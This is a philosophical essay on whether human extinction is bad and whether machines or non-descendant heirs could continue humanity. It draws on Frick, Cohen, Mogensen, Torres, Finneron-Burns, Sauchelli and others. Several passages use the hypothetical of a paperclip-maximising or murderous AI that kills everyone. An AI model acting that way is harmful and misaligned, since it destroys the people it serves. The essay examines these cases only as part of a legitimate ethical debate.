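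Any debt is owed to the people who made the sacrifices, but their hopes may have been about the species. If someone gave up their life so that *Homo sapiens* would last, artificial successors would not fulfil that hope. This is the first reason that seems to require human descendants in particular. It depends on what some people wanted, however, and would not apply to someone who had made sacrifices for knowledge or justice.

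### Frick on the final value of humanity

The reasons so far concern future individuals, living people or the dead. Johann Frick's is about humanity as a whole. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he sets aside the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives and argues instead as follows:

1. Humanity has final value because of its distinctive capacities, such as language, reason, art and sensitivity to moral reasons.
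2. The right response to something with final value includes being disposed to ensure that it survives.
3. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives, whatever the number of happy lives this would add.

Fanciullo notes that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. The comparison fits a common attitude, since most people want humanity to continue far into the future, but few want the Earth to hold as many people as possible at any one time. Someone who loves tigers might similarly want tigers always to exist without wanting as many of them as possible.

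Frick's argument gives the last generation a reason to have children without assuming that humanity has interests. Humanity, like the painting in the vault, could have final value without having interests.

It is less clear whether successors would be enough, because the capacities Frick values need not be human. Suppose artificial successors could talk, reason, compose music and understand why cruelty is wrong. By Frick's first premise, they would have final value too. How this affects our reason to preserve humanity depends on what exactly has final value.

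Perhaps it is good that the world contains *some* beings with these capacities, and humans matter because they are the ones we know about. Hans Jonas held a similar view, calling humans the "foothold for a moral universe", the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility. If that is the reason for keeping us, it would give no grounds to regret human extinction as long as a machine that took moral responsibility survived.

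Alternatively, the value may belong to humanity itself, and the capacities may explain why humanity has it. A man may love his wife for her wit and kindness and still not be willing to exchange her for someone wittier and kinder. Frick's comparisons favour this reading, since we would not burn a great painting to get an equally great new one. But it is unclear what has this value. It could be the biological species, or it could be a civilisation with its languages, music and arguments, which people could in principle pass on to non-humans.

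Frick's list of capacities gives little support to the biological answer. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humans have evolved by the year 802,701 into the Eloi, who are small, gentle and dim. The Eloi descend from us in an unbroken line but lack most of what Frick values, so descent is not enough to preserve humanity's value as he explains it. Descent might still be necessary, but that would need a further argument.

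Fanciullo thinks views like Frick's face a problem even if we leave successors aside. In Fanciullo's example, humanity continues indefinitely, but every life falls just short of being worth living. The lives then improve one at a time until every life is just barely worth living. If only welfare matters, survival becomes better than extinction once the good in these lives outweighs the bad. If humanity also has final value, we would expect survival to become better a little earlier, while the bad still outweighs the good. Frick would then have to say that we should continue humanity even though the lives in it are, taken together, bad for the people who live them. He could deny that final value counts in such cases, but Fanciullo thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary.

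I don't think this is fatal. Anyone who believes in more than one kind of value must accept some trade-offs, and a modest final value would outweigh only a slight balance of bad over good. Frick also says that humanity's value calls for it to flourish, so he might be able to explain why that value fades as lives get worse. But the trade-off is uncomfortable, because the people who bore the burden of humanity's survival would be those whose lives were not worth living.

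### Conservatism about value

G. A. Cohen offered a more general defence of preferring a particular valuable thing to an equally good substitute. He called this preference conservatism, in a sense that has little to do with party politics. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Cohen's description of a bias in favour of keeping what has value, "even in the face of replacing it by something of greater value". For example, a college with a fine old hall has a reason to keep it even if a finer one could be built in its place, though a much better replacement might outweigh that reason.

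Cohen distinguished two forms of this attitude. Someone may want to keep a thing because of their own relationship to it, as with a grandmother's ring (personal valuing), or because of the value it has, whoever owns it (particular valuing). Jacob Nebel later distinguished three explanations of the conservative bias. The reason to keep a thing might come from the fact that it already exists, from our valuing it, or from the way its destruction affects the thing itself. Nebel prefers the third explanation, which comes closest to treating extinction as something that happens to humanity. Even this explanation need not imply that humanity has interests, because it also applies to things that have none, such as a college hall.

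Conservatism gives the clearest reason so far for refusing even superior successors. If humanity is an existing thing with great value, a better civilisation of machines would not fully make up for losing it. But the view does not automatically favour our biological descendants. Mogensen suggests that a conservative would naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people today, which would exclude radically alien descendants. Such a conservative would regret humanity being succeeded by the Eloi, even though they descend from us.

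Mogensen also doubts that humanity is the right sort of thing to conserve. Cohen's bias applies to things that are valuable on the whole, and he did not extend it to unjust social arrangements that have some good features. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species that did this had lost its worthy status. For someone who values every species as an irreplaceable particular, conservatism may even count against humanity, since humans destroy so many other species. Mogensen cites a finding that recent extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians are at least as high as those that caused the five great mass extinctions.

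Nozick's verdict seems too harsh, because most people had no part in the Holocaust and many died resisting it. We also preserve cathedrals that forced labourers helped to build. But Mogensen is right that conservatism alone cannot show that humanity is worth keeping, because it only covers how to treat something once we have decided that it is valuable overall.

### Whether extinction could be good

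Some arguments imply that the last generation would be doing the right thing. The simplest relies on negative utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would support painlessly killing everyone. Mogensen points out that it would actually support ending all sentient life, since animals would go on suffering without us. Few philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously.

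A more popular idea is that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, while adding a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour extinction too, because some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the others will count for nothing. Mogensen answers that the argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. He uses an example with two people, in which the numbers stand for how well their lives go and any number above zero is a life worth living:

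| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B differs from A only by an extra life worth living, so according to the asymmetry B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So C is not worse than A, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea loses a point, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral addition has cancelled the loss. John Broome, who discovered the problem, calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and takes the problem as a reason to reject the idea that extra lives are neutral. But anyone who keeps the idea can't assume that a few miserable lives make the whole future bad.

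Greedy neutrality can also cancel good things, which is a problem for Frick. Suppose that Afryea is at 6 in outcome B, and that both people are at 5 in outcome C. The asymmetry implies that C is no better than A, because C only adds a happy life. But C is better than B, so B cannot be better than A, even though Afryea is one point better off in B. Frick hoped to combine the neutrality of extra lives with the final value of humanity to conclude that survival is better overall. Mogensen worries that the neutrality of future lives could cancel humanity's final value as well, so that extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival.

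Perfectionists, who value excellence in art, science and other pursuits, might also welcome an early end to humanity. Thomas Hurka argues that we should not simply add up achievements. In Mogensen's example, Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been greater as a whole if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If later generations will achieve less than earlier ones, perhaps humanity should likewise stop near its peak. But the history of a species is probably not much like a career. Coppola's weak films may detract from his record, whereas a mediocre century would still contain people with lives of their own, few of whom would think they had diminished earlier achievements.

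The best-known argument that human extinction would not be bad concerns animals. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Mogensen says that people who doubt that extinction would be bad are mostly worried about farmed animals and wild animals whose habitats we destroy. He thinks the argument depends on several uncertain assumptions. One is that our treatment of animals will stay as bad as it is or get worse, but the near-universal prohibition of slavery shows that people can abandon an entrenched cruelty. On a utilitarian view, the loss of wild animals is bad only if their lives are generally good, but many of them starve, fall ill or are killed by predators. Mogensen adds that an asteroid or a hostile AI would probably kill animals along with people.

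That last reply does not work for the childless last generation, whose death would end factory farming and leave the forests standing. The animal argument is strongest when extinction is peaceful. Mogensen still suspects that extinction would be very bad, though he thinks these arguments should make us less certain.

### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about how much worse it is when the last person dies. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the step from nobody dying to 80% dying was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. They counted those who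 chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw a different version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised a very long and happy future if humanity survived. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among 1,251 British and 855 American participants, leaving out those who ranked the outcomes differently:

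| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, with a utopia for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. Among 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. This result fits the explanation, but people who already thought extinction uniquely bad are also more likely to take up that cause.

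The zebra result suggests that people think more about the species when the victims are not human. Even so, most participants thought losing the first 80% of zebras was worse than losing the final 20%. Those who thought losing the final 20% was worse may have been concerned about the species, the savannah, or whether their grandchildren could see zebras.

The sterilisation version is the closest to the case of the childless last generation, but its result is shaky. In the American sample, which the team recruited to check the British findings, the difference between sterilisation and death was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Sterilising 80% of people against their will would also do them terrible harm, so a participant could rate that step as worse and still think a voluntary extinction would be a great loss.

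In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked why people think extinction is bad, though they did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said human extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, participants thought extinction was bad whether or not it involved suffering, which is hard to reconcile with an equivalence view unless they were thinking of lives cut short.

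"The loss of all human progress" could mean that nobody would be left to use what humans had learned, or that humans would no longer be the ones making progress. Artificial successors could prevent the first loss but not the second, and the survey answers don't show which people had in mind.

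## What would count as humanity continuing

Suppose that conscious machines gradually take over people's work, people have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies of old age. The machines go on doing science, writing music and looking after one another. Humanity has gone extinct if the word means the species *Homo sapiens*, but it continues if the word means intelligent life that began on Earth.

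People use "humanity" to mean either the human species or its legacy. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on the survival of the species, partly because they think most people share that goal. They call an unstoppably powerful AI system "misaligned" if deploying it would make the Earth a place where the human species cannot survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records speakers who think that machines could carry on the human legacy. One argument it lists is that AI-led missions could leave a time capsule of human knowledge and DNA in space, which would preserve something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ended. Such a capsule would preserve information about humans but no living people, roughly as an old tooth preserved information about the dire wolf.

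Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that people who all oppose "human extinction" may want opposite things. One might want our species to survive, while another might welcome its replacement by a species they consider superior.

### Three cases in which the species survives

On the simplest definition, humanity is all the human beings there are, and it goes extinct when the last one dies. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that this is too simple, because *Homo sapiens* could live on in futures that most of us would find as troubling as extinction, and she gives three examples.

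In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children, but the population will never recover. Finneron-Burns expects most people to ask what the point is, though a utilitarian who adds up happiness might think a few happy lives much better than none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" as an existential catastrophe, his term for an event that permanently ruins the prospects of intelligent life from Earth.

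It is hard to say how many people would have to survive for humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns takes this difficulty as a sign that counting people is the wrong approach. Biology gives a partial answer, since a population that is too small lacks the genetic diversity to last. Torres cites estimates of the minimum for humans that range from 150 to 40,000 people. But a population below the minimum still exists, even though it is doomed. The northern white rhino is in that position and is not yet considered extinct.

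In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. People are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language and make no art or scientific discoveries. Finneron-Burns thinks many people would deny that humanity had survived, because they wanted to preserve what makes humans unusual. Derek Parfit described people who care most about science, the arts and moral progress. Such people would have no reason to prefer this future to an empty Earth.

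In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just survive as it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns points out that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, in which case humanity ends when flourishing does. Or it might be what makes humanity valuable, so that humanity could continue without flourishing but would no longer be worth preserving.

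One way to choose between these readings is to imagine the damage undone. Suppose the world government falls after a century and people's lives become good again. We would naturally say that humanity had recovered, not that a second humanity had begun. We would say the same if, after the virus, somebody's immune grandchildren regained the power of reason. So both futures look more like humanity surviving in a terrible state than like humanity ending. This is compatible with Finneron-Burns's main point that people who want humanity to survive want more than the survival of the species.

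One of Frick's own cases supports her. He imagines humans continuing as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that the others ever existed. Every generation might reason well and live happily, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. If he is right, it matters how generations are linked as well as what each one is like.

### Adding human bodies to the definition

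If the survival of the species isn't enough for humanity to continue, we could define humanity by what humans do, which is to reason, create culture, make discoveries and flourish. But then humanity could outlast humans. Finneron-Burns imagines that people upload their minds by copying them onto computers in a way that preserves their memories, values and consciousness. Alternatively, an AI might become conscious without being a copy of anyone. Such machines could do science and feel emotions, and they would never catch a disease. If humanity requires only abilities and flourishing, it would continue in them and might do better than before.

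Finneron-Burns rejects this result. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so it ends in all three of her cases and also if machines replace us, whatever those machines can do. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. It may matter *to us* that humans rather than robots write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

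Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this unconvincing because we need a strong enough reason for kinship to matter before it should guide practical choices, such as which policies to adopt. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to act on the preference, but it is less damaging to the definition, which is partly meant to capture what people actually care about.

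Evolution is a bigger problem for the definition. Finneron-Burns uses "humans" to mean members of *Homo sapiens*. Suppose that in half a million years our descendants still read Shakespeare but have slightly different bodies and belong to a different species. On a strict reading of her definition, humanity would be extinct. Yet she presumes that most researchers on existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this, and she takes that as a sign that people don't really care about preserving the species itself. She could extend "human bodies" to include those of close descendants, but she would then have to say how close.

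She also concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. This does not follow from the definition. If humanity means something with a human body, a world of happy, thoughtful machines contains no humanity, but it might still be much better than a world of bare rock.

Her comparison of humanity to a forest is more helpful. We can preserve a forest without wanting more forests, but only if new trees grow as the old ones die. If someone replaces each dead oak with a pine, then after a few centuries there is still a forest, but it is no longer an oak forest. Two foresters who disagreed about whether "the forest" had survived would still agree on all the facts about the trees.

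### Dying out and being succeeded

"Extinction" is ambiguous too. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions at least six types and defines three of them:

- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and has no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

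Suppose that genetic engineers create a new species of "posthumans", and *Homo sapiens* later dies out. That is terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same is true if the successors are intelligent machines. In a well-known thought experiment, somebody tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Even this isn't final extinction, because the AI is a successor. But it is normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips contains nothing that most people value. Torres adds that being replaced by machines that behaved exactly like us but felt nothing would also be normative extinction, at least for those who think that nothing has value without consciousness.

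Torres has also used "terminal extinction" in a narrower sense. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres applies the term only to cases in which we leave no successors, and contrasts it with phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. Biologists draw the same distinction in ordinary evolution. The dodo left no descendants, whereas some dinosaurs have living descendants, the birds. Replacement by machines doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the machines would be our successors but not our biological offspring.

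Whether human extinction has occurred depends on what counts as human. Torres's minimal definition says that human extinction has occurred if humanity existed at one time and did not exist at some later time. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Together, these definitions imply that a superintelligent AI could murder every person on Earth without causing human extinction, because the AI would be intelligent and would come from Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a stricter definition that includes *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres suggests that if the murderous AI met that standard, its crime would be more like genocide than the killing of all humanity.

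This objection to broad definitions would be decisive only if nothing short of extinction could be a catastrophe. Bostrom can still condemn the paperclip future, because his idea of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of any desirable future. Torres is also too quick to conclude that people who use a broad definition don't ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives. Some openly say they don't, but a person could count future machines as part of humanity and still think that killing eight billion people to make room for them would be monstrous.

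Critch and Krueger distinguish voluntary from involuntary extinction. Humanity might die out even though people could have prevented it at every point, for example if a last generation chose to have no children. An AI that led humanity to such an end would not be "misaligned" in their sense, because the Earth would have remained fit for humans throughout. They say this possibility may be very important, but they set it aside and advise reading "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction" in some places.

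### Whether a machine could be one of us

Sauchelli instead starts by asking what kind of thing we are, because people fear that AI will destroy *us*. He considers two popular answers.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. An organism replaces its matter all the time, and on one account it continues to exist as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough. Animalism leads quickly to a conclusion about machines:

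1. We are essentially living organisms.
2. A non-biological machine is not a living organism.
3. So no non-biological machine can be one of us.

If this is right, the end of *Homo sapiens* in a machine takeover would be our extinction, however wise or kind the machines were.

On the psychological view, we are minds. Its supporters imagine a surgeon moving your brain into another body, with your memories and character going with it. Many people think you would wake up in the new body. If doctors instead kept your body alive after it had permanently lost all mental life, you would seemingly no longer exist, even though the organism would.

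If we are minds, some machines might be among us. Sauchelli describes a version of the view on which a mind like ours needs consciousness and continuity over time in its memories, intentions, plans and character. What an AI would need in order to qualify then depends on what minds can be made of:

- If consciousness requires certain biological material, an AI would need that material as well as consciousness. An engineered organic brain might qualify, but a data centre could not.
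- If functionalism is true, meaning that a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of, an AI would need only the right mental states, properly connected. Sauchelli suggests that such AIs might count as our exceptionally gifted brethren.

If the psychological view is right and memory is essential to our survival, an event that wiped everyone's memories could be an existential catastrophe for us even if everyone stayed biologically alive. Sauchelli doesn't choose between the two views. He doubts that any current AI system is one of us, because he isn't yet convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that a machine might deserve moral consideration without being one of us, as many animals do.

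His argument about the psychological view needs another step. Continuity of memory and character explains how someone remains the same person from one day to the next. An upload could be continuous with a particular human in this way, but an AI built from scratch would not be. That can't disqualify the AI, since a newborn baby isn't psychologically continuous with anyone either, and babies are certainly part of humanity. But having the right kind of mind doesn't seem to be enough. If it were, humanity could survive our deaths merely because distant aliens happened to have minds like ours, which is hard to believe. For humanity to continue in other beings, it seems they must both resemble us and have some connection to us.

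### Distant descendants and dangerous machines

Several writers on existential risk accept that humanity could continue in another species. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Finneron-Burns, writes that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his term "humanity" should include them. His reason is that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Greaves, quoted by Sauchelli, makes the more limited claim that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a distinct species, this would not "in and of itself be cause for concern".

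Sauchelli gives an example that makes it attractive to think humanity could continue as a different species. In it, environmental damage leads our successors to develop new inherited traits, and biologists rightly classify them as a new species. The successors speak some of our languages, enjoy our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some researchers would not call this our extinction.

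He sees the challenge as finding a definition of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous AI. He tries a property he calls *H*, which something has if it is either a member of *Homo sapiens* or a biological organism properly related to our species. An animalist could say that we are essentially organisms with *H*. To be properly related to us, a later species would have to descend from ours and keep key features, such as walking on two legs, using tools and language, living in complex societies and passing on culture.

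This "H-animalism" includes the evolved successors and excludes every non-biological machine, but it excludes some people we might want to include. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. H-animalists would have to call this extinction, even if everyone's mind survived and they later returned to biological bodies. Sauchelli also worries that *H* is unsuited to defining our nature, and "*Homo sapiens* or anything properly related to it" does look more like a list of who is included than an account of what we are.

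The psychological view easily allows for humanity to continue in artificial bodies, but it can't exclude an AI just because the AI is dangerous. A machine might have a rich and continuous conscious life and still want to kill everyone else. Ord's definition rules out a paperclip maker that cannot respond to moral reasons, but it would include a machine that understood morality and chose to ignore it.

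We should not expect any definition of "us" to solve this problem, since a murderer is still a human being. If one person killed everyone else on Earth, humanity would survive until that person died, but that would be no comfort. Similarly, a dangerous AI might be one of us, and we would still have good reason to stop it.

### Wide descent

If humanity can continue only in beings connected to us, we need to know what sort of connection is enough. H-animalism requires biological ancestry. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) describes a much broader relation. It distinguishes narrow humanity, the biological species, from wide humanity, the whole network of people and the languages, institutions, tools and domestic animals they depend on. Anything that depends on this network and contributes to it, such as a toothbrush, is a "wide human".

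Roden's reason for the idea is that culture and technology helped to make us what we are. For example, dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so the first dairy farmers unknowingly changed their descendants' bodies. Much of what we think of as human ability also depends on things outside our bodies. Few of us could multiply large numbers without written numerals and a method somebody taught us.

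Roden defines a wide human descendant in two steps:

- Something is a wide descendant if a process involving technology produced it from some part of the network, whether that part was biological, technological or a mixture.
- Anything that a wide descendant produces through such a process is also a wide descendant.

An AI that human engineers design is therefore a wide descendant of humanity. So is any AI that it designs, and so on without limit.

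But Roden does not count every wide descendant as human. He says a descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the network and to function and reproduce independently, much as a domestic animal can go feral. He compares this "disconnection" to a new species budding off from an old one. Posthumans in this sense may or may not be conscious, kind or clever, and he argues that we can't judge their lives properly until some exist or are about to.

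Wide descent is therefore a real connection, but it requires very little. The paperclip maker is as much our wide descendant as a machine that writes music and cares for its friends. Wide descent alone can't show that humanity has continued, and Roden doesn't claim that it can. The example of Wells's Eloi suggests that biological descent alone can't show this either.

### Five futures compared

The table applies these definitions to five futures. In the first, a few people survive but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus permanently destroys human reason. In the third, our descendants evolve into a new species with minds like ours. In the fourth, humans die out peacefully and leave conscious machines that respond to moral reasons. In the fifth, an unconscious paperclip maker kills everyone. "Yes" means that humanity survives, except in the bottom two rows, which show whether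 we leave wide descendants and which of Torres's types of extinction occurs, with "terminal" used in the 2023 sense.

The definitions differ most on the future with the peaceful machines. People may agree about everything that happens in that future and still disagree about whether to call it "extinction" or "survival", so it is clearer to say which things survive and then argue about whether the things that don't survive matter.

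| Definition | Tiny remnant | Reason destroyed | New species | Conscious machines | Paperclip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No | No | Not on a strict reading | No | No |
| Intelligent life from Earth (Bostrom) | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans and any new moral agents we give rise to (Ord) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
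| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Organisms with *H* (H-animalism) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minds like ours (psychological view) | Yes | Depends which mental states matter | Yes | Yes, if machines can have such minds | No |
| *Wide descendants?* | Humans remain | Humans remain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Type of extinction* | None yet | None | Phyletic | Terminal but not final | Terminal and normative |

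## Whether biological descent matters in itself

A machine that replaced humanity would have no human parents, but it would probably also differ from us in body, mind and values. Someone who objects to it could be objecting to any of these differences. To find out whether biological descent matters in itself, we need to consider successors who have no human parents but are otherwise like us.

### Two ships

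Imagine that Earth will soon become uninhabitable and that two ships leave for distant planets. Each carries artificial wombs, a large library and several hundred elderly volunteers who will bring up a hundred children. The first ship also carries embryos conceived by couples on Earth. The second carries a file of genetic data and a machine that can build a fertilised egg out of simple chemicals. The children on the second ship will be genetically identical to those on the first, but their cells will not descend from the cells of anyone on Earth.

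Suppose that the two planets have the same history from then on, even in small details. On the second planet, people start having babies as soon as the first children grow up, so the chain of reproduction is broken only once. Is the second planet's future any worse?

The second future doesn't seem worse for the people in it. A woman born there a thousand years later might learn about the machine and find it merely curious. Someone with Cohen's conservative bias might prefer the first ship because it keeps an existing thing going, but that assumes the lineage is what's worth keeping, rather than, say, the human form, which both ships preserve. Anyone who still thinks the second future is worse needs another reason.

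Further cases change more of the heirs' features:

| Heirs | Unbroken descent | Human bodies | Alive | Minds like ours | Human culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children of human parents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children grown from stored data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living people with a different body chemistry | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines raised on human culture | No | No | No | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
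| Descendants changed beyond recognition | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

If unbroken descent had great value in itself, we should be strongly drawn to the descendants in the bottom row, who otherwise have only being alive in common with us. Yet it is hard to see why anyone would prefer them to the children grown from data. A defender of descent can reply that it adds value only to heirs who also resemble us, as a signature adds value to a fine painting but not to a blank canvas. That view is coherent and consistent with the bottom row. The two ships remain the better test because the resemblance there is perfect.

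### Kinship and adoption

Kinship is the most natural reason to care about descent. People favour their own children, and most of us think they are entitled to. Future humans, unlike machines, will be our descendants, so perhaps we may favour them in the same way.

The obvious objection is that adoptive parents have as much reason as other parents to put their children first, which suggests that the reason comes from raising a child and sharing a life with them. None of the volunteers on either ship is related to the children, so they would have that reason just as adoptive parents do.

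In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, Rulli (2014) tests the wish for a genetic child with a hypothetical case. You have just decided to become a parent, and you learn that the local fire station has taken in a newborn who needs a family. You could adopt the baby with little trouble or expense. Rulli assumes for the sake of argument that you have a duty to adopt, and that you may set it aside only for something central to your life. She considers eight reasons for wanting a genetic child and concludes that none justifies setting the duty aside, except possibly a woman's wish to experience pregnancy.

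Physical resemblance is too trivial to justify valuing genetic descent. Similarity of character matters more, but a good parent has to be able to do without it. If two musicians badly want a musical child and have one with no ear for music, they will be disappointed in the child. The wish to carry on a family's customs is no reason to prefer a genetic child either, because adopted children learn their family's language and traditions as readily as anyone. Procreation is also a poor way to achieve genetic immortality, since your child has half your genes, your grandchild has a quarter, and after ten generations the share is below a thousandth.

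Most of this also applies to humanity, except the point about dilution. A child gets only half of its genes from you, but the other half comes from another human, so the species passes on nearly all of its common genes in every generation. Someone who wanted human genes to last would get that from ordinary reproduction, but also from the second ship.

Only one of the arguments Rulli considers, from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, makes the biological process itself important. He suggests that you have a special reason to care about your own future partly because a continuous biological process connects you now with you later. A similar process connects a parent with a genetic child, so the parent has a similar reason to care about the child. This would distinguish the couples' embryos from the cells the machine builds.

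Kolodny himself calls the idea a "doubly speculative conjecture", and Rulli points out that it does not by itself support the preference for having genetic children, because a reason to favour a genetic child who already exists is not a reason to create one instead of adopting. The same objection applies to humanity's successors, because choosing between them is largely choosing whom to create. Kolodny's process also links particular parents to particular children, so it gives a childless person no link to anybody in the future, though childless people can care as much as parents do about whether humanity goes on.

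### What relatives can tell us

David Velleman (2005) gives a more down-to-earth defence of biological ties in *Family History*. He describes his great-grandmother Golda, who moved with her husband from Ukraine to London and then to New York, and wonders whether his own restlessness came from them. He thinks people learn what they are like by knowing others who are like them, and that relatives are the nearest thing they have to a mirror for their own character. In countries that let adopted people see their records, about half search for their birth parents at some point. Velleman concludes that it is wrong to create children from anonymous donors, because doing so deliberately deprives them of something most people rely on.

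Haslanger disputes the moral weight that Velleman puts on these ties. In *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009), she observes that people with certain predispositions are sometimes badly suited to raising children who share them. But even if Velleman is right, the value he describes comes from resemblance. He says he would recognise a doppelgänger as his own type, and an unrelated double would presumably teach him as much about himself as a brother does. Descent matters on his account because relatives are usually alike.

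He also mentions family stories, which can give meaning to a person's life. The link to real ancestors seems to matter more here, since Velleman would not exist if Golda had stayed in Ukraine. Yet he suspects that the value of these stories also rests on resemblance. The children on the second ship would have no relatives to learn from, which could be a real loss to them. The loss would be much smaller if the file came with letters and films of the people whose genomes it records, and would be gone within a few generations.

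### Life as a condition of consciousness

Biology would matter a great deal if consciousness were possible only in living things. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, writing brilliant books and playing superb chess without being aware of any of it. He thinks few would, and for the same reason he doubts that unconscious successors would have much value.

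Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that today's AI systems are in the sleepwalker's condition or worse. They imagine an AI that begs for its life and a premature baby who cannot speak, with only enough power to keep one of them going. They say we should unplug the AI, for roughly these reasons:

1. To be a subject of experience, a thing must have a boundary that marks it off from everything around it.
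2. Boundaries break down over time unless something keeps rebuilding them.
3. Only a system that continually produces its own parts can do this. Biologists call such self-production autopoiesis, and living things have it.
4. Current AI systems run on hardware that other people manufactured, and they don't produce their own parts.
5. So they are not subjects, however well they imitate one.

The argument depends on a form of idealism that holds that experience is fundamental and that a living body is how a subject looks from the outside. Many philosophers and scientists will reject that starting point. Even for those who accept idealism, the argument's first step is doubtful. A bacterium has the kind of boundary that Bekkers and Ciaunica describe, but it is far from obvious that being a bacterium feels like anything. They answer that being a subject is more basic than having particular feelings,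 as a pool of water is more basic than the waves on it. But when we ask whether successors could enjoy their lives, most of us care about those particular feelings.

They add that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated storm is wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) has a fair reply to this, which is that critics need to specify what physical structure the simulation leaves out. Autopoiesis is at least a definite answer. Some other answers are weaker. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, includes the claim that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a person would not be conscious, because consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. (It notes that such a duplicate might be impossible anyway, since in our atmosphere it would breathe out sand.)

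Bekkers and Ciaunica do not make that claim about carbon. They accept that a silicon system that truly produced itself would be a candidate for consciousness, and would regard it as a new form of life. They do require a subject to have kept itself alive from the very beginning, which rules out an adult that a machine assembles instantly. The children on the second ship meet this condition as well as anyone does, because each grows from a single cell. So even on this strict view, a conscious being does not need human ancestors, though it does need to be alive and to have grown.

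### The argument from aliens

Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel reach a more permissive conclusion without relying on any theory of consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, argue from what probably exists elsewhere in the universe:

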